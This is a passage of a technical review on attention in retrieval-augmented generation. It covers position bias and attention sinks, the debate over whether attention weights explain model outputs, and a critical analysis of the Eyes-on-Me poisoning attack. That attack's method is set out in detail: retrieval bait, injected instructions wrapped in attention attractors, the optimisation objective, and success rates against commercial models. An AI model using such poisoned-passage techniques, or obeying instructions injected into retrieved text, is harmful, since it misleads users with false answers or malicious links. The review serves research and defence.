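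The end has an advantage for another reason. Each layer adds the result of attention to a token's existing vector, so the last token keeps much of its own information. In a RAG prompt, that token usually belongs to the question or the operator's formatting, so a preference for the last passage more likely comes from RoPE, the method that many models use to represent word order. RoPE favours nearby tokens, according to research cited in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026). Chowdhury doesn't claim that training can't overcome the initial bias.

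### Attention sinks

The first token of a prompt is the most common attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that this token gets the largest attention weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

The usual explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to in the prompt must still attend to something. During training, such heads learn to attend to a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the head's output. The first token works well for this because every later token can attend to it. Sinks can also form on full stops, line breaks and other tokens with little meaning.

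Experiments that change the softmax support this explanation. One version adds 1 to the sum by which it divides:

weight of a token = e^(its score) / (1 + sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

If ten tokens each have a score of −5, the ordinary softmax gives each 10% of the attention. The altered version gives each about 0.6%, so the head can contribute almost nothing without needing a sink. Su and colleagues report that this change cut the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%. Some newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, have a similar extra term that each head learns during training.

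*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a model without an attention sink may still have position bias, overlooking text in the middle of its input, and that nobody currently reports how often this happens.

### Attacks that use sinks

The clearest attack on sinks requires control over the model's training. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which is meant to make a trained model forget chosen information. Their attacker secretly trains the model to recall that information whenever a trigger phrase appears. The trigger worked better at the start of the prompt, where sinks form, than in the middle or at the end. The attacker also used training to control the size of the value vectors there. Someone who writes a retrieved passage normally can't place a trigger at the start, because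 the operator's instructions come first, and can't control the value vectors through training, because they have no access to the model's weights.

In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered images so that models describing them formed attention sinks in their own responses. This increased hallucinated sentences by up to 10.9% and hallucinated words by up to 12.7%. The attack also worked on commercial models such as GPT-4o, but it relies on images rather than retrieved text.

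A passage's author might be able to create a sink away from the start of the prompt. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that long repetitions of a word can activate the mechanism that normally marks the first token. In Llama-2, the repeated words received about as much attention as an ordinary sink, and the model drifted into unrelated text. Some text without exact repetition had the same effect. This could disrupt an answer, but Yona and colleagues didn't show that it could produce a particular false one. They developed a patch that prevents the problem without reducing performance on other tasks.

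Sinks may also form in ordinary passages. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports weaker sinks that arise mainly in the middle layers, in models from 11 families. An attacker who added sink tokens might increase a passage's attention share but have little effect on the answer, because a typical sink passes on almost no information. None of these three attacks involved a poisoned passage competing with benign ones, so it is still unknown whether sinks can help an attacker in RAG.

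### Position bias inside the retriever

Position matters during retrieval, before the generator processes any text, because many retrievers give more weight to the start of a passage. These retrievers often take a passage's embedding from a single token, called the pooling token. If that token attends mostly to the opening words, the embedding represents the opening better than the rest. A passage with the right answer near its end may then rank too low to be included in the prompt.

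Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2027) measured this effect and tried to reduce it. Their paper, *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, was released in June 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference. They used passages of 500 to 1,024 words, with questions about the beginning, middle or end of each. Their correction spreads the pooling token's attention more evenly over the passage but leaves its attention to itself unchanged. The scores below (nDCG@10, out of 100) are higher when the right passage appears nearer the top of the results. The corrected scores are for a moderate version, which moves attention halfway towards an even spread in the later half of the layers.

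| Retriever | Correction | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-multilingual-base | None | 87.2 | 78.0 | 72.2 |
| gte-multilingual-base | Moderate | 85.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 |
| bge-m3-dense | None | 88.8 | 78.4 | 71.9 |
| bge-m3-dense | Moderate | 86.6 | 80.6 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | None | 88.5 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Moderate | 83.1 | 81.2 | 75.1 |

Without the correction, scores were 15 to 23 points lower for information at the end of a passage than for information at the beginning. The correction reduced the gap to between 8 and 11 points but somewhat lowered scores for the beginning. Making attention fully even in those layers lowered scores for the beginning more, by about 11 points for one retriever.

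The bias probably comes largely from training data. News articles put important facts first, and in MS MARCO, a common source of training data for retrievers, the relevant text also tends to come early. Yu and colleagues trained eight models on four sets of about 41,000 examples. The relevant text was always at the beginning in one set, in the middle in another and at the end in a third, while the fourth mixed the three positions equally. All eight models came to favour the position where the relevant text appeared in training, and training on the mixed set reduced their sensitivity to position by 56–87% on tests designed to measure it.

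An attacker can exploit this bias by putting the text that matches the question at the start of a poisoned passage, while people who write benign documents have no reason to write for the retriever. The advantage is probably small in a corpus of short passages, such as the 100-word pieces of Wikipedia that Zou and colleagues searched. In another of Michail and colleagues' tests, the gap between the best and worst positions for gte-multilingual-base was 21% of the best score in documents of up to 512 tokens and 62% in documents of up to 2,048 tokens.

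### What position is worth to an attacker

The attacker has much less control over where a passage appears in the generator's prompt. The system usually orders passages by the retriever's or reranker's score, which it also uses to choose which passages to include, so the attacker can move a passage only by changing that score.

A good position also seems to help little when the prompt contains only a few passages. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) placed one relevant passage at different positions among four weakly distracting ones. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B ranged from 79.0% with the relevant passage second to 82.7% with it last. They then replaced one weak distractor with a strong one, a passage that lacks the answer but still tends to make the model attempt one. This strong distractor, the closest thing in their experiment to a poisoned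 passage, lowered accuracy by about 6 points in third place and about 7 in fifth, so its presence mattered far more than its position.

The effect nearly disappeared with real search results. Cuconasu and colleagues took the top five passages from several retrieval systems and tried five orderings, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions each model used best. No ordering did significantly better than random shuffling. They suggest that good positions help distracting passages as much as relevant ones, and retrievers often rank both highly. For more than 60% of questions, the top ten results included at least one strong distractor.

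Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the model and the prompt. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which used two to five passages, Llama and Gemma relied more on early passages, Mistral relied more on both early and late ones, and Qwen spread its attention more evenly. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports that models relied more on the first documents when the documents were in ranked order, but about equally on documents in every position when the order was shuffled. Its prompts were short, and the bias may be stronger in longer ones.

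Position therefore probably explains little of PoisonedRAG's 48% success rate when one of the five passages was poisoned. *DenialRAG* (2026), a later attack, provides more direct evidence. Its success rate showed no steady trend as its passage moved from first to fifth place.

Attackers do control where an injected instruction appears within their own text, and this can matter more. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks on long documents, moving the instruction from the front to the end raised the success rate from 53% to 87% when the model was reviewing code. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found a similar effect in rerankers built on language models. In one method of ranking several passages at once, instructions at the end of a passage typically did about 20 points better than those at the front for most Qwen3 models. The instruction's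 placement made little difference when the model compared only two passages.

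## When attention weights misstate what caused an output

A passage can receive extra attention because of its position rather than its content, and that attention may or may not change the model's answer. Researchers have argued about whether it does since 2019, when many were using maps of attention weights to explain what their models did. Such a map might highlight the word "waste" in a film review that a model has classed as negative. This explanation is plausible, meaning it makes sense to people, but it is faithful only if attention to "waste" helped produce the classification. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and conclude that attention maps can suggest explanations but only interventions on the model can test them.

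### Very different weights, almost the same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models much smaller than today's generators. Most used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then gave each word one weight, and the model predicted from the weighted average of the vectors. Some models sorted film reviews, tweets, news articles or hospital discharge summaries into two classes. Others answered questions about news articles and short artificial stories, or judged whether one sentence followed from another.

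Jain and Wallace compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: the gradient, which is how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word's input, and how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. A correlation of 1 would mean that attention ranked the words in the same order as the other measure. The correlation between attention and the gradient was about 0.37 for film reviews and 0.20 for questions about CNN articles. The gradient and deletion measures usually agreed with each other more than either did with attention.

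Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models while leaving the word vectors alone. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found weights almost as different as their measure allowed. In one film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the model gave the review a 1% chance of being positive either way. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

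In simpler models that processed each word separately before averaging, the correlation between attention and the gradient rose to about 0.65 for film reviews and 0.48 for the CNN questions. These two exceptions suggest that mixing information between words weakens the correlation. A BiLSTM does this mixing before the attention layer, so the vector for "was" may already contain much of the information from "waste". A generator's layers mix information between the passages in a RAG prompt in a similar way.

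The other exception was the discharge summaries of patients with diabetes. Changing the weights there did change the prediction, probably because only a few words in each summary indicated the disease. A single poisoned passage may resemble this case more than the film review, because the attacker's answer often appears nowhere else in the prompt.

### Removing the words with the most weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of rearranging them. Their models sorted each text into one of five or ten classes, such as question topics or review ratings. They set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model chose a different class. For comparison, they did the same with a weight chosen at random.

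In the models the paper describes in most detail, the last attention layer weighs whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed only about 9–14% of decisions, depending on the dataset. This is partly because sentences often repeat the same information. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences. The weights were still somewhat informative, because removing the top sentence nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one.

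Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the decision changed. If attention identified the items that mattered most, removing them in order of weight should have changed the decision after few removals. Removing them in order of gradient usually took fewer. In all 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, the two orders did about equally well. This supports the explanation that a high weight on a word's vector may reflect information from other words.

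### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace separated the attention weights from the part of the model that computes them. Each set of alternative weights worked for only one text, and no trained model had produced it. The alternatives were also easy to find, because the average film review has 179 tokens and a researcher can therefore adjust 179 weights to match a single output number. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that finding a second explanation doesn't make the original one false.

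They repeated the two-class experiments with better controls. As one control, they trained models with every attention weight fixed at the same value. On the two news datasets, F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. A task that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything, so they dropped both datasets. They also trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the copies' attention weights already differed a lot, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

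Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, and the new models performed about as well as the originals. To see whether the new weights were equally informative, they gave them to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. These were its F1 scores:

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
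|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simpler model on every dataset. The weights from the model trained to attend differently were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. Ordinary attention weights therefore contain information about which words matter, even though another model can reach the same predictions with different weights.

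The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing, and they accept that their own trained models should worry anyone who expects attention to give a single true explanation. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes training that moves a model's attention away from chosen words, and people found the resulting attention maps believable. This matters to anyone who inspects the attention of a model someone else trained.

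### From small classifiers to language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small classifiers with one attention weight per word. Serrano and Smith warn that their test may not carry over to language models, because almost any change could alter the output when a model chooses among thousands of possible next tokens. Language models also depend on attention far more than these classifiers do. Spreading attention evenly made no real difference to the news classifiers, but when Michalak and Abreu evened out a language model's attention to the needle, the model gave almost no correct answers.

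In some experiments on language models, more attention still had no clear effect. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) made four models with up to 3.2 billion parameters attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24% in the models for which they report the change. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, and may have got worse in the larger one. In OPT-1.3B, gains at some distances offset losses at others.

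This is weak evidence about retrieved facts, because the tokens that got the extra attention carry little content. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase only for tokens five places back, but they were looking for effects at distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to an attacker's situation, since it compares five texts inserted into a model's context to change its behaviour. In 36 matched cases, the text that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. The only effective text scored 0.427 for attention, while another with no effect scored 0.466. These figures are averages over all the heads in one layer, so they could miss a few important heads. The texts also differed in meaning, which may have affected behaviour more than attention did.

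Other interventions have changed what language models write. Hsieh and colleagues improved accuracy by correcting attention for position, and Kahardipraja and colleagues got models to write out a poem's title by forcing certain heads to attend to it. Attention can therefore control a generator's output, but the negative results give reason to doubt that the amount of attention indicates the size of its effect.

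### The part of attention that can make a difference

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) try to make attention weights usable as explanations by removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They build on an earlier proof that different attention weights can give a head the same output. If the text has more tokens than a value vector has entries, the weights can change in ways that cancel out in the weighted sum of value vectors. This is almost always possible in a RAG prompt, because ten 100-word passages contain more than a thousand tokens and a value vector in the original transformer has only 64 entries.

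Their method splits each set of weights into two parts:

attention weights = efficient attention + remainder

Attention weights consist of efficient attention plus a remainder that adds up to zero and contributes nothing to the weighted sum. Efficient attention therefore adds up to 1 and gives the same output as the original weights. For fixed value vectors, any two sets of weights that give the same output have the same efficient attention. Naim and Asher argue that efficient attention has a causal role in the prediction and that its weights are never negative, so people can read them as ordinary shares of attention.

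The claim about negative weights is false, as an example with three tokens shows. To keep the arithmetic simple, each value vector is a single number:

| Value | Original weight | Efficient weight | Original contribution | Efficient contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| −1 | 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of weights add up to 1 and give an output of 0.97, but one efficient weight is negative. The published proof works for two tokens but fails when it adds a third, because it treats the first two weights as if they still added up to 1. The last row shows a more practical problem. The token's value is zero, so it can't contribute to the output, yet its weight rises from 0.01 to 0.33. In this example, efficient attention is a worse guide than the original weights to what produced the output.

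The causal claim holds only for the output of the attention layer, which must change if efficient attention changes and the value vectors stay the same. The model's answer can still stay the same, because later parts of the model can turn different outputs into the same answer. For example, a classifier that labels every output above zero as positive gives 0.97 and 0.50 the same label.

Naim and Asher experimented with the same kind of small classifier as Wiegreffe and Pinter, using four of the same datasets. Replacing the original weights with efficient attention left predictions almost unchanged, as the algebra guarantees. To show that different efficient attention gives different predictions, they subtracted every weight from 1 and applied their method to the result. The predictions did change, but the intervention was extreme, because in a 100-word text the new weights would add up to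 99 instead of 1.

They also report that efficient attention tends to be fairly uniform. If that is true of language models too, efficient attention would do little to help identify one influential passage among ten.

### Weight multiplied by value

A simpler correction is to take the value vectors into account. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure how much a token contributes to a head's output as

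size of contribution = attention weight × length of the transformed value vector

The transformed vector is the value vector after the model has converted it into the form the next part of the network uses. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 2. The first contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The second contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, almost seven times as much, even though it receives a third of the attention.

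Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, a transformer that analyses text instead of generating it, using 992 Wikipedia extracts. The separator tokens that mark the end of each paragraph received very large weights but contributed little. Their weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the more attention a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be. Attention sinks in models that generate text follow the same pattern. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, although both received similar attention weights.

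For ordinary words, the correlation between weight and length was close to zero (−0.06), and in an average head the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean. Raw attention weights are therefore probably less misleading for comparing two passages of normal prose than for judging a passage full of separators or punctuation. The lengths varied much more in some heads, ranging from 0.96 to 12.66 in the most variable one.

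Length is also an incomplete measure of influence because it ignores direction. Two tokens that each contribute a vector of length 0.4 cancel out if the vectors point in opposite directions. A long vector may also carry grammatical information that doesn't affect which name the model writes. Gema and colleagues' method of finding important heads accounts for direction by measuring how much each value vector raises or lowers the answer's score.

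A later layer may cancel even that effect. For example, if a head copies a false name from the poisoned passage and raises that name's score by 2, but a later layer lowers it by 2, the copying doesn't change the answer.

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in an experimental transformer in which each layer takes a weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs. These weights apply to layers, not tokens. In one part of the network, removing the source with about 60% of the weight lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.25, while removing a source with less than half that weight lowered it by 6.38.

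### Attending to one thing and answering with another

An attention head can attend to the right word and still pass on a different one. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) edited the internal vectors of open reasoning models without changing the prompt text. One experiment used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model normally completes with "Mary". Certain heads do this by attending to "Mary" and copying it.

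Ou's edit introduced another name, such as "Alice". The heads still attended to "Mary", at 100–120% of the normal level, but they passed on "Alice". Two of the three models then usually wrote "Alice", while the effect on the third model's final word was weaker. After a random edit of the same size, the heads passed on neither name.

In another experiment, Ou asked two models to write a haiku about one topic and edited their internal vectors to introduce a different one. Both models wrote about the introduced topic, even though attention to the requested topic rose to between two and three and a half times its normal level in the model where Ou measured it. Ou then blocked attention to the requested topic. Without the edit, this made both models lose the topic every time, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere did no harm. With the edit, blocking attention to the topic made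 no difference, even though the measured attention was higher than without the edit.

These experiments show that a model may attend closely to an accurate passage and still answer with something else. They don't show that a poisoned passage could have this effect, because an attacker who can only add text to a corpus can't edit the model's internal vectors.

In *Logit-Attention Divergence*, Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between attention and answers that arose without tampering. They gave models a caption and several numbered images, and asked which image matched. With eight images, LLaVA-OneVision chose the seventh almost half the time and never chose the fourth. In five examples where the fourth image was correct, the model's attention peaked there on average, but its answer scores peaked at the third.

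Five examples are too few to show how common this is. A larger test used 1,000 sets of four similar images, for which random guessing would be right 25% of the time:

| How the image was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 49.6% |
| Most attention | 42.4% |
| Most attention, corrected for position | 64.4% |
| Full method, which also corrects the answer scores | 71.1% |

Uncorrected attention was worse than the model's own answers at identifying the right image. After correction for position, it did much better, as in Hsieh and colleagues' experiments with text. The model's attention therefore contained information about the right image that the model often failed to use in its answers.

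The gap depended heavily on the task. On a test of spotting forged images, the model's answers were right 35% of the time, while its corrected attention was right 86% of the time. On five other tasks, corrected attention was at most 3.5 percentage points better than the answers, and on one it was slightly worse. These comparisons show that attention and answers can diverge, but not where in the network the information was lost.

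### Showing that attention caused an answer

Some uses of attention weights can work even if attention does not cause the output. A detector can work if poisoned passages tend to receive unusual amounts of attention, at least until attackers adapt. Someone who designs passages to attract attention, because attention correlates with success, may also succeed for another reason, such as clearer wording. But a defence that limits the attention a passage receives can work only if that attention helps to produce the false answer.

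Lowering the attention on a passage without changing its wording can show how much of its success depends on attention. Suppose two passages make the same false claim in the same place in the prompt. A plain one succeeds on 40% of questions, and one worded to attract attention succeeds on 70%. If lowering the attention on the second passage to the plain passage's level reduces its success rate to 50%, attention accounts for about 20 of the 30 points between them, and the wording produced the other 10 in some other way.

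The reverse test raises attention to the plain passage by the same amount. If the passage's success rate stays at 40%, extra attention alone does not raise it, and the wording must also have changed what the heads passed on. Both tests need a control like Ou's, which changes attention elsewhere by the same amount.

If two poisoned passages give the same false answer, blocking attention to either one alone may change nothing, because the other can compensate, just as attention heads can compensate for one another. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that neither passage mattered. A thorough test would also block each passage's indirect influence through later passages.

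The software that switches off heads can also be wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an existing program that was supposed to remove one head at a time from GPT-2. The program set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer had combined the results of all its heads. It therefore removed a mixture of every head's output, so its results were weak evidence about the head the researcher meant to test.

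## Passages written to attract attention

If attention helps to produce answers, an attacker could add text to a passage just to draw attention to something else in it. In *Eyes-on-Me*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) built an attack based on this idea. Their poisoned passage contains a bait on some subject, meant to get the passage retrieved, and an injected instruction for the generator. A few extra tokens, which they call an attention attractor, surround each of these. The tokens are meant to make the model attend to the content between them, and make no claim and give no command themselves.

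The attacker needs to know less in advance than with PoisonedRAG, which targets one exact question at a time. In this attack, the attacker picks a common word, such as "president", as a trigger and targets any question that contains it.

### What the attack optimises

Earlier attacks of this kind search for text that makes a particular output more probable. Eyes-on-Me instead measures attention from the summary token, the one token whose final vector the model uses for its output. In a generator, this is the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes the first word of its answer. In many retrievers, it is the pooling token that supplies the passage's embedding. The attacker tries to maximise

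total attention = sum of the attention weights from the summary token to every token of the content, over a chosen set of heads

Suppose the set has three heads, and the summary token gives the injected instruction 0.10 of its attention in the first head, 0.25 in the second and 0.05 in the third. The total is 0.40, out of a possible 3. If different surrounding words raise these values to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.20, the total rises to 1.10, and the attacker prefers those words. The attacker makes this comparison once for the retriever, with the bait as the content, and once for the generator, with the instruction as the content.

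Surrounding words can change the attention paid to an unchanged sentence. Text before the sentence affects its tokens' vectors and therefore their keys. In a generator, the causal rule prevents later text from affecting those keys, but later text can still affect the summary token's query. Some retrievers have no causal rule, so text on either side can change the keys.

Only some heads count towards the total. To choose them, Chen and colleagues took one question and one passage from MS MARCO, optimised attractors from several starting points, and measured how strongly each head's attention to the content correlated with success. For the retriever, success meant similarity between passage and question, and for the generator it meant the log-probability of the first token of the output the attacker wanted. The main experiments used the heads with correlations above 0.9. Within one layer of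 Gemma-2B, the correlations of the eight heads ranged from −0.52 to 0.95.

The correlation of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the measurements came from variations on a single passage. A model has hundreds of heads, so a few may track success by chance. A head will also correlate strongly if its attention rises steadily while the text improves for some other reason. But the chosen heads were useful on other passages and datasets, so pure chance is unlikely.

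### Why the text can be reused

An attractor is optimised to draw attention to whatever lies between its two halves, and the objective doesn't include the answer the attacker wants. The attacker can therefore, in principle, keep the same attractor and swap the bait or the instruction. Text optimised to make a particular output more probable fits only that target, so the attacker has to start again for each new output or trigger.

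The simplest version of Eyes-on-Me, in which the bait is a fixed template with a gap for the trigger, saves a lot of time. One optimisation took five minutes on a single high-end processor and worked for any number of triggers. Phantom, an earlier trigger-based attack, took five minutes per trigger, so a hundred triggers would need more than eight hours. The most successful version of Eyes-on-Me has a language model write a new bait for each trigger, which adds a minute per trigger. Its total time therefore also grows with the number of triggers, at about the same rate as for model-written passages with no attractor.

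A passage optimised for one trigger isn't guaranteed to work with another, because attention to a sentence also depends on the sentence's own keys. Chen and colleagues tested this by optimising passages for three triggers and then replacing each trigger with five others. The passages succeeded 71% of the time with their original triggers and 62% on average with the 15 replacements, whose individual results ranged from 28% to 100%.

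Much of this variation came from the new trigger. Passages moved to "amazon" succeeded 56%, 97% and 100% of the time, while those moved to "netflix" succeeded 28% and 32% of the time. The passage optimised for "infection" succeeded more often with "president" (85%) than with its own trigger (67%). So an attacker can often reuse an attractor, but has to test it to know whether it works for a given subject.

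### One poisoned passage among a thousand

For the main test, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 question-passage pairs from each of MS MARCO, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They added one poisoned passage of about 60 tokens and retrieved five passages per question. Each dataset had five triggers, each appearing in 0.5–1% of the questions. Ordinary passages also mentioned the triggers, so the poisoned passage had to compete with them. A language model wrote the test questions, which the attacker never saw.

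The attacker had full (white-box) access to the retriever and generator. The experiments covered 18 settings, using two retrievers and three generators. The generators were Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2B, which are very small by current standards, at roughly 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. An attack succeeded only if the retriever returned the poisoned passage and the generator then followed its instructions.

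The average success rates across the 18 settings were:

| Bait | Without attractor | With attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Not reported | 31.2% |
| Written by a language model | 26.4% | 57.8% |

All the passages carried the same kind of injected instruction. Adding an attractor to the model-written bait more than doubled its success rate, which is the best evidence that the attractor has an effect. The success rate ranged from 26.2% to 87.5% depending on the setting.

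Without the missing figure, nobody can tell how much of the 31.2% came from the attractor and how much from the template and the instruction. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the length of the attractor from zero upwards, and the plotted success rates lie between roughly 35% and 55%. A passage with no attractor therefore seems to have succeeded about a third of the time or more in that experiment. A very short attractor did worse than none, probably because it made the passage resemble the question less without drawing much attention.

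The 57.8% result is 2.2 times that of the model-written passage, the strongest alternative with a clear source. The abstract reports an improvement of 2.6 times by putting earlier work at 21.9%, but that figure matches no average in the main table. The paper attributes it to the best methods that optimise their text, but two such methods, Phantom and GCG, averaged 11.8% and 7.5% with one of the two retrievers.

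The main table also gives identical figures for one comparison attack on different datasets and retrievers, which separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce. A copying error is the simplest explanation. It wouldn't affect the figures for Eyes-on-Me, but it makes that attack's figures unusable as a baseline.

Chen and colleagues revised *Eyes-on-Me* in December 2025, adding more results for the version with a model-written bait but keeping the 21.9% figure. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted the paper, and the lay summary on the conference's website repeats the figure of 2.6 times.

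### Did the attractor work on the retriever or the generator?

An attractor could raise the success rate by getting the passage retrieved more often, by making the generator obey more often, or both. The generator's behaviour is easiest to see in a test of defences, where Chen and colleagues counted how often Llama-3.2-1B obeyed the instruction once it had the passage:

| Defence | Model-written bait, no attractor | Template with attractor | Model-written bait with attractor |
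|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for unnatural text | 96.1% | 66.3% | 72.2% |
| Paraphrasing the input | 60.7% | 56.0% | 63.7% |
| Warning in the prompt | 88.6% | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Random changes to the text | 72.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Separate check by a language model | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filter rejects passages to which a language model assigns low probability, and it had little effect on fluent text. The generator therefore received the instruction without an attractor and followed it 96.1% of the time (top left figure), which left little room for improvement. Adding an attractor made the passage easier for the filter to detect, and clearly helped only when random changes had damaged the text.

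For this generator, most of the attractor's contribution in the main test probably came from retrieval. The other two generators may have followed instructions less reliably, leaving more room for the attractor to affect their answers. If retrieval accounts for most of the gain, Eyes-on-Me provides better evidence about attention in retrievers than about attention in generators.

Chen and colleagues also credit the attention objective with making the attack insensitive to position. When they placed the poisoned passage in each of the first five positions, the variance in the generator's compliance was 0.39 for the template with an attractor and 3.46 for Phantom. But the variance was 1.11 for a model-written passage without an attractor, so a plainly worded instruction was already fairly insensitive to position, at least in a prompt with five short passages.

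### Transfer to models the attacker can't inspect

An attacker usually has no access to the weights of a commercial model. Chen and colleagues therefore tried the five passages that had worked best on other models, with 20 questions for each. They tested the two halves of each passage separately, giving retrievers only the bait with its attractor and generators only the instruction with its attractor.

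The bait reached the top five 96.6% of the time on average, and never less than 86%, on retrievers not used in the optimisation. The instruction worked 97.8% of the time on unseen generators, including two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (96–99%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (98–99%).

These rates are very high, but the test appears to lack a control. Testing the same bait and instruction without attractors would show how much the attractors added. Plain injected instructions often succeed, as with the 96.1% for Llama-3.2-1B, and GPT-4o-mini might have followed this one just as often without attractors. Testing only the most successful passages also raises the figures.

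Contriever gives a particular reason for doubt. It has no summary token and makes its embedding by averaging over all the tokens in a passage. Chen and colleagues list such retrievers as a case in which the attack may be weaker. Yet Contriever returned the passages every time, possibly because the bait repeats the trigger several times in a few sentences.

In the *Eyes-on-Me* experiment, two commercial models obeyed an instruction in a passage that the researchers gave them directly. The experiment didn't test whether a commercial search system would have retrieved the passage, or whether the whole passage would have worked as well as its halves. It therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the conference summary's statement that *Eyes-on-Me* "easily fooled major commercial AI systems".

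### Where the attack fails

The 57.8% average appears to come from an easy goal, making the model begin its answer with a set sentence. Attacks with harder goals succeeded less often. With a template bait, the success rate was 36.7% for the set sentence, 19.4% for asking users their age and 4.0% for inserting a malicious link. With a model-written bait, the rates were 65.8%, 28.2% and 9.7%. The link would probably be the most useful of the three to a criminal. Chen and colleagues suggest that it succeeded least often because web addresses are rare in training data and so are hard for models to reproduce.

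Common triggers also defeat the attack, because more ordinary passages compete for the five places. These were the rates at which the poisoned passage was among the five retrieved:

| Frequency of the trigger | Template with attractor | Model-written bait with attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05% | 85.4% | 94.2% |
| 0.05–0.1% | 40.4% | 78.4% |
| 0.1–0.5% | 30.1% | 74.8% |
| 1–5% | 3.0% | 16.0% |

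The two lowest bands cover frequencies below one passage in a thousand, so these were presumably measured on a larger collection than the test corpus. If so, many of the rarest triggers may have had no competing passages, which would make retrieval in 85% of cases unimpressive.

The size of the corpus should matter for the same reason. If a word occurs in 0.5% of passages, an attacker's passage containing it competes with about five others in a corpus of 1,000. In a corpus of a million, it competes with about 5,000 for only a handful of places in the results. Corpus size may affect other attacks similarly. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which success declined as the corpus grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. PoisonedRAG can still do well in a corpus of millions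 because its passages very closely match one known question. An attacker who knows only a trigger can't match the question as closely.

The separate check, which asks a language model to examine the text for signs of harm, stopped every version of the attack. Chen and colleagues consider it impractical because it requires an additional large model for every question, though an operator with more at stake might still use it. An answer that opens with an irrelevant slogan is also easy to recognise. A plausible false fact would be harder for the checking model to catch, so the 0% result is little evidence that the check would stop attacks that use false content.

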